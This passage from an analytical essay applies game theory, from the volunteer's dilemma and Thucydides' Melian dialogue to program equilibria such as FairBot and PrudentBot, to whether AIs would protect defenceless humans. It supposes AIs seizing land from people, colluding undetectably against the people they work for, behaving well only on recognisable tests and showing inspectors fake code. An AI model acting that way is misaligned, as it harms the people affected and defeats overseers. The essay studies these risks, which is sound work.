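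Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the five can't coordinate and all reason in the same way, each will act just often enough to make the others indifferent between acting and waiting. An observer that acts loses 5 for certain, and its action makes a difference worth 10 only if the other four all wait. It is therefore indifferent when the chance that all four wait is one half. This means each observer waits with a probability of about 0.84, and the chance that all five wait is 42 per cent. With only two observers, the chance that both wait is 25 per cent.

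In the condition for restraint, more observers always meant more protection because each observer's response was fixed. If observers leave the penalty to one another, adding more observers can make the humans less safe. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance who will impose the penalty, for example whichever AI sells the most to the actor. They could also share the loss, which would then be only 1 each.

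A penalty might also benefit the observer that imposes it. An AI that condemns the actor may draw attention to how well it treats its own humans and win customers. It might also use the scandal as an excuse to charge the actor more. But if another supplier doesn't care about the scandal, the actor will buy from that supplier instead, and the observer that raised its price will lose a customer.

The evidence route largely avoids the problem, since an observer that stops dealing with a likely cheat is protecting itself. But if finding out what happened to the people takes effort and the news spreads freely, all five observers may wait for another AI to investigate and report it.

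### When kindness looks like weakness

A well-known argument that mercy damages a reputation appears in the historian Thucydides' account of talks between Athens and Melos. In 416 BC Athens sent a force to Melos, a small island that wanted to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta, and demanded that it submit. The Melians asked whether they could remain neutral and be friends of Athens. The Athenians answered that the friendship of Melos would hurt them more than its hatred, because their subjects would take friendship as a sign of weakness and hatred as a sign of power.

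The Melians warned that other neutral states would conclude they were next. The Athenians replied that they worried less about neutrals on the mainland than about independent islanders and their own restless subjects. Melos refused to submit but surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the men they captured and sold the women and children into slavery. Nobody knows how closely Thucydides' dialogue follows what the two sides said, but the reasoning is easy to apply to AIs.

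Athens's subjects wanted to know whether it was strong enough to crush a revolt, not whether it would treat them fairly. Suppose they thought there was a 60 per cent chance that it was, and expected a strong power to spare a place like Melos 30 per cent of the time and a weak one 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, sparing Melos would lower their belief in Athens's strength to 33 per cent, and destroying it would raise that belief to 91 per cent. Observers who pay close attention to how an actor treats the weak can therefore still make things worse for the weak.

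AIs that trade with the actor may also be its rivals, so they could ask both questions. Suppose four of the five observers would cut their dealings by half after mistreatment, and one would increase them by half. The actor's expected loss is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 20 × (4 − 1) = 24, and it leaves the people alone. If two of the five admire ruthlessness and would increase their dealings by half, while the other three would cut theirs by half, the expected loss falls to 8 and the actor takes the land.

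However, the comparison with Melos is weaker when the victims are completely helpless. The Melians had walls and hoped for help from Sparta, so an observer might have thought Athens was afraid to attack them. Nobody would think an AI spared ten million unarmed farmers out of fear. The AI could make this even clearer by showing its strength in some other way, such as a weapons test.

A rival might still conclude that the actor is soft, since an actor that gives up land for people who can do nothing for it may care about them. The rival could then demand chips or territory in return for not harming those people. An actor that spared its humans only for its reputation could ignore the threat, but it might have trouble convincing the rival that it didn't care about them.

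Athens's treatment of the weak doesn't seem to have decided its fate. The historian Xenophon writes that when Athens lost the Peloponnesian War in 404 BC, its people feared they would suffer what they had done to the Melians and others. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city. Sparta refused because of what Athens had done for Greece in the wars against Persia.

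## Reading another agent's code instead of watching its conduct

So far, the chip maker has had to judge the actor by what it does. If it could read the actor's code instead, it might find one rule for paying suppliers on time and another for clearing people off useful land. It would then know how the actor treats suppliers, and would learn nothing more about that from news from the ten million people. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might be able to inspect another AI's mind to check whether it will steal from them, rather than having to guess. If that proved too hard, they might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or build a joint successor.

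### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study this with a two-player prisoner's dilemma played only once. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating, so two selfish players who can't see each other's plans both defect.

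Now suppose that each player submits a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's code first. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied this game in 2004 and called its stable outcomes program equilibria (recounted in Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*). These are Nash equilibria in which the players choose programs instead of moves.

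The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits anything else against a CliqueBot gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. But CliqueBot will defect against a program that differs from it only by a stray comment. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues warn in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that a world of CliqueBots would be close to a war between cliques.

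### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot looks at what the other program does instead of how it is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Otherwise it defects. No other program can exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's axioms prove only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this outcome is harder to predict. Each needs proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both should fail to find it and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first, as did Critch.

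The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if the statement had a proof. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument for the FairBots goes as follows:

1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find it, learn that the other was going to cooperate, and cooperate too. P would then be true.
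3. Step 2 follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it. The system therefore proves "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that L has a proof. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, and by step 3, P is then true. We have shown that if L has a proof, P is true. This statement is L, so we have proved L, and P follows.

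The result depends on FairBot needing a proof before it cooperates. If a program instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, two copies of it will defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms both outcomes with computer-checked proofs.

A real program can't search through proofs forever. Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate if they check only proofs up to a length limit, as long as that limit is high enough. According to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), how high it must be is an open problem.

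### How PrudentBot exploits the defenceless and keeps its partners

CooperateBot is a program that always cooperates. FairBot cooperates with it and gets 2, although it could have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, so they designed PrudentBot.

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and also defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The test with DefectBot shows whether the other program ever retaliates. FairBot passes because it can't find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so it defects. CooperateBot fails because it cooperates even with DefectBot. (PrudentBot needs slightly stronger axioms for this test, because it has to prove that FairBot's search will fail.)

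Barasz and colleagues proved that PrudentBot can't be exploited, that it cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and that it defects against CooperateBot. FairBot can read this defection in PrudentBot's code but cooperates anyway, because its rule depends only on how PrudentBot will treat FairBot. An agent can therefore exploit the defenceless openly, and its peers will still cooperate with it.

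PrudentBot's partners don't need to share its design either. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that FairBot, a slightly modified PrudentBot and two other programs all cooperate with one another. One of the four usually runs its partner's code and copies the partner's choice. Occasionally it cooperates without running the code, so that two copies don't simulate each other forever.

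Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The patient is technically in a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. They call the example facetious, but they think most of us treat many things in the world this way without qualms.

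They allow two exceptions. If the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, the host might well negotiate with it. And if we cared about viruses about as much as we care about our friends, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. The ten million people can't use the first exception because nothing they do hurts the AI that rules them. Adopting FairBot's rule wouldn't make them safer, for the same reason. Their only hope is the second exception, that some AI cares about them.

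### Agents that others can partly read

Philosophers discussed similar agents before anyone wrote FairBot. David Gauthier called an agent transparent if others can see all its intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that nobody thinks humans are transparent, but that we predict each other well enough to be at least "translucent". Firms and countries may be easier to read than people because they often have to deliberate in public.

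Peter Danielson proposed a rule for such agents called reciprocal cooperation. An agent following it cooperates if the other agent would cooperate in return but would defect against a defector, and otherwise defects. CooperateBot would cooperate either way, so a reciprocal cooperator exploits it. PrudentBot does the same, though its designers reached that result by different reasoning.

Seeing an agent's intentions may not be enough, because the agent could ignore them when it acts. The encyclopedia suggests that transparent agents may do better if they can bind themselves to a fixed procedure. A program is such a procedure only if nobody replaces it after the inspection.

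Translucency can be enough to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose a partner judges agents correctly with probability *r*, cooperates with those it thinks are honest and defects against the rest. An honest agent cooperates and gets 2 if judged correctly and 0 if not, for an average of 2*r*. A cheat defects and gets 1 if judged correctly and 3 if not, for an average of 3 − 2*r*. Honesty is better when *r* is above 3/4, even if the partner doesn't know how the agent treats anyone else.

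### A program that protects the defenceless

Inspection can also help the defenceless. An invented program, ProtectorBot, cooperates only with programs that it can prove will cooperate with both ProtectorBot and CooperateBot. FairBot passes this test, and so does another ProtectorBot, by the same reasoning from Löb's theorem. PrudentBot fails, so ProtectorBot defects against it, and PrudentBot defects in return. The table gives the payoff to the program at the start of each row.

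| Program | Meets CooperateBot | Meets FairBot | Meets PrudentBot | Meets ProtectorBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ProtectorBot | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 1 by exploiting each CooperateBot it meets and loses 1 each time it meets a ProtectorBot. It ends up 1 ahead if it meets three CooperateBots and two ProtectorBots, but 1 behind if those numbers are reversed, in which case its owner would do better to submit FairBot.

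ProtectorBot also loses 1 each time it meets a PrudentBot, while FairBot loses nothing. An observer that doesn't value the defenceless would therefore rather be a FairBot, for the same reason that observers leave penalties to one another. If the threat works, no PrudentBots are left to punish and the loss disappears. But ProtectorBot then does exactly as well as FairBot, so nothing stops protectors from gradually turning into FairBots, after which PrudentBots can come back.

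Barasz and colleagues point out that an agent that reads another agent's code can reward or punish any feature of it. They mention JustBot, which cooperates with whoever cooperates with FairBot, but they don't expect to meet such programs in nature. ProtectorBot is just as unlikely to arise by accident. Someone would have to build it, or an AI that cared about humans would have to choose its rule.

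*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports a tournament among nine strategies, including a close relative of ProtectorBot. In each game, one player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally with a recipient or keeps it all. The recipient has no say, so its position is closer to that of the ten million people, although each strategy played both roles. The strategies were short documents in ordinary language. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required.

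One strategy, Chivalry, treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. Four of the nine strategies took from the player who always shares, and Chivalry took from exactly those four. Glass calculates that with a sum of 60, exploiting unconditional sharers is profitable only if the sharers outnumber players like Chivalry by more than about five to one.

This ratio is much better for the defenceless than the one-to-one ratio in the prisoner's dilemma, but it depends on how Glass scores the game. The second 30 a player receives is worth much less than the first 30, so a dictator gains little by keeping everything and loses a lot when a protector refuses to share. If an AI valued every extra data centre as much as the last, the ratio would be one to one again.

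Glass also included a strategy with the opposite norm, Cooperation Coalition, which refuses to share with anyone who shares with exploiters and so takes from players who always share. It is meant to stop cooperators from becoming so generous that exploiters can live off them. Cooperation Coalition finished second and Chivalry third, while the player who always shares finished eighth. Each norm punishes what the other requires, and Glass finds that the mix of strategies determines whether unconditional sharers survive. AIs that read each other's code could adopt either norm, and under Cooperation Coalition's they would punish kindness to the defenceless.

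### What inspection does to each route

Perfect inspection closes the evidence route, but the norm route remains open and may become stronger, because inspection also reveals how an AI treats humans. The actor in the earlier example could take the land if it hid the mistreatment well enough. Suppose instead that two of its five partners are protectors that can read its code, and the other three don't care. Each protector is certain to find out and halves its dealings with the actor, so the actor loses 2 × 0.5 × 20 = 20. That is more than the 10 it would save, so the actor leaves the people alone. The protectors could also respond to a plan before the actor carried it out.

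But if the actor can read their code too, it knows which of its partners are protectors. It can buy from the other three, or wait until the protectors no longer matter. AIs planning a joint seizure could also use inspection to find out which of them were sticklers. Levine warns that agents able to read each other could collude against the people they work for in ways that humans can neither match nor detect.

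Inspecting code relieves only some of the fears behind the precedent route. A weak AI might learn from its stronger peers' code that they rob humans but never AIs. But it can't read the code of AIs that don't exist yet, and those may be the ones it has most reason to fear.

### The evidence loses its value gradually

Real inspection would make mistakes, so observers can still learn something from the actor's conduct. Take the chip maker that gave the actor a 0.6 chance of being trustworthy, and believed that trustworthy AIs treat humans well 90 per cent of the time and untrustworthy AIs do so 30 per cent of the time. Suppose it first inspects the actor's code with a method that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time.

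Out of 100 such AIs, 54 of the 60 trustworthy ones pass, and so do 4 of the 40 others. The probability that an AI that passes is trustworthy is therefore 54 ÷ 58, or about 0.93. Trust then rises to 0.98 if the chip maker learns that the AI treats humans well, and falls to 0.66 if it learns that the AI treats them badly. The difference, 0.32, is half of what it was without inspection.

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy. As before, the actor has five partners worth 20 each, each partner has a 0.8 chance of learning about the mistreatment, and willingness to deal equals trust.

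| Inspection is right | Difference in trust, *d* | Actor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time (no better than a coin toss) | 0.64 | 51 |
| 80% | 0.49 | 39 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 15 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 3 |

Mistreating the humans saves the actor 10, so the evidence route protects them until inspection is about 97 per cent accurate. With higher stakes, the protection would last beyond that point. If each partner were worth 200 to the actor, the expected loss from mistreatment at 99 per cent accuracy would be about 34, so treating the humans well would still be worthwhile.

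These figures assume that an AI that can fool code inspectors is no better than others at faking good treatment of humans. If the same AIs are good at both, seeing an AI treat humans well adds less evidence to the inspection result.

### How much AIs need to see before they cooperate

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much programs need to know about each other in order to cooperate. Eight programs played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight it was facing, instead of its opponent's code. The researchers measured transparency, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed. They also set a caution level. At 0.8, a program cooperated only if it put a probability of at least 0.8 on facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew that opponent's identity.

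The researchers then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. With caution at 0.8 and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. Raising transparency to 0.48 made full cooperation possible, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for information about the programs' behavior, and 0.07 for information about the text of their code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

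Some of these outcomes depend on an unsolved problem about the length of certain proofs. If the researchers assumed the wrong answer, populations still cooperate fully at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

AIs might therefore start to trust each other well before inspection is perfect. How an AI treats humans would still be informative at that point, but an observer that already knew enough to cooperate might not check. Reputation could then stop protecting humans sooner than the table above suggests. AIs with a lot at stake would presumably want all the evidence they could get.

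Duclaux and colleagues study cooperation because it can be a form of collusion, for example when one AI is supposed to report another's misconduct to humans. They don't test what happens to defenceless agents. Their eight programs did include CooperateBot, which at full transparency survived in most populations alongside a FairBot with a limited proof search. But none of the eight both exploited CooperateBot and won this FairBot's cooperation. CooperateBot might have done much worse in a population with PrudentBot, which combines those two abilities.

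### Whether AIs could read each other at all

The theorems assume that agents exchange their code perfectly and have enough time to search for proofs. Barasz and colleagues call this setup artificial and say they have shown only that such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. Glass recounts that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, attempts to analyse it went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

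Language models are better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. ProtectorBot has to find out nearly the same thing. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better.

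Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other in either a repeated prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. Each pair played ten matches. Between matches, each model could see its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. During play, the programs could also read each other's current code. The researchers told some models only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

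The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first match. In later matches they did this much less and mostly responded to how the opponent had played. This suggests that agents may prefer to judge each other by conduct even when they can freely read each other's code. But the models writing the programs could study the opponent's last program between matches, so the models may have done the reading then instead.

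The deceptive models took some points from the cooperative ones but did not clearly outperform their opponents. In simulated evolution among the three types, the pure score-maximisers took over in the coin game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established in the prisoner's dilemma. All the games had two players, so no model could lose a partner by mistreating a third party.

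A short program is also far easier to read than a neural network, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Levine writes that even the engineers who design today's models can often follow a model's thinking only by reading the reasoning it writes out, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything. Duclaux and colleagues admit a large gap between their toy programs and such networks, but expect tools for studying a network's internal workings to help close it.

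Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about much more capable AIs, which might be able to read networks that humans can't. They also argue that AIs would have good reason to put a lot of effort into making themselves readable, because agents that can guarantee their promises can make many deals that others can't. This is plausible for AIs that design their successors from scratch, but less so for an AI whose own trained weights are hard to read, since it would have to prove that a more readable version of itself had the same goals.

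### Staged transparency and secrets

An AI could also show its inspectors something other than the code it will run. Duclaux and colleagues consider a case where each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but makes a different choice. They prove that the only stable outcomes in which players don't choose at random are then those of the game without inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect.

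One example is an observer that can test an AI but not see inside it. Testing deters the AI from misbehaving only if it can't tell a test from a real situation, because otherwise it can behave well on every test and do as it likes elsewhere. Reading the AI's code would be safer, but the observer would still have to know that the AI was running that code and would keep running it. A cleverer AI might also write code whose real purpose a less capable inspector would miss, and when two AIs first meet, neither may know which is cleverer.

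Honest AIs also have reasons to keep their code private. If the chip maker could read or run a copy of the actor's code, it could work out the highest price the actor would pay for chips and charge that price. An enemy could search the code for weaknesses. The two AIs could reduce this danger by having a program they both trusted read the code and report only whether it was safe to deal with. But they would first have to agree on that program and make sure neither had tampered with it.

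As long as such worries keep AIs from opening their code, they have to rely on conduct as evidence of each other's trustworthiness. An AI that wants to look trustworthy might prefer to let inspectors visit its farms, because the people there know much less about its weapons and prices than its code would reveal.
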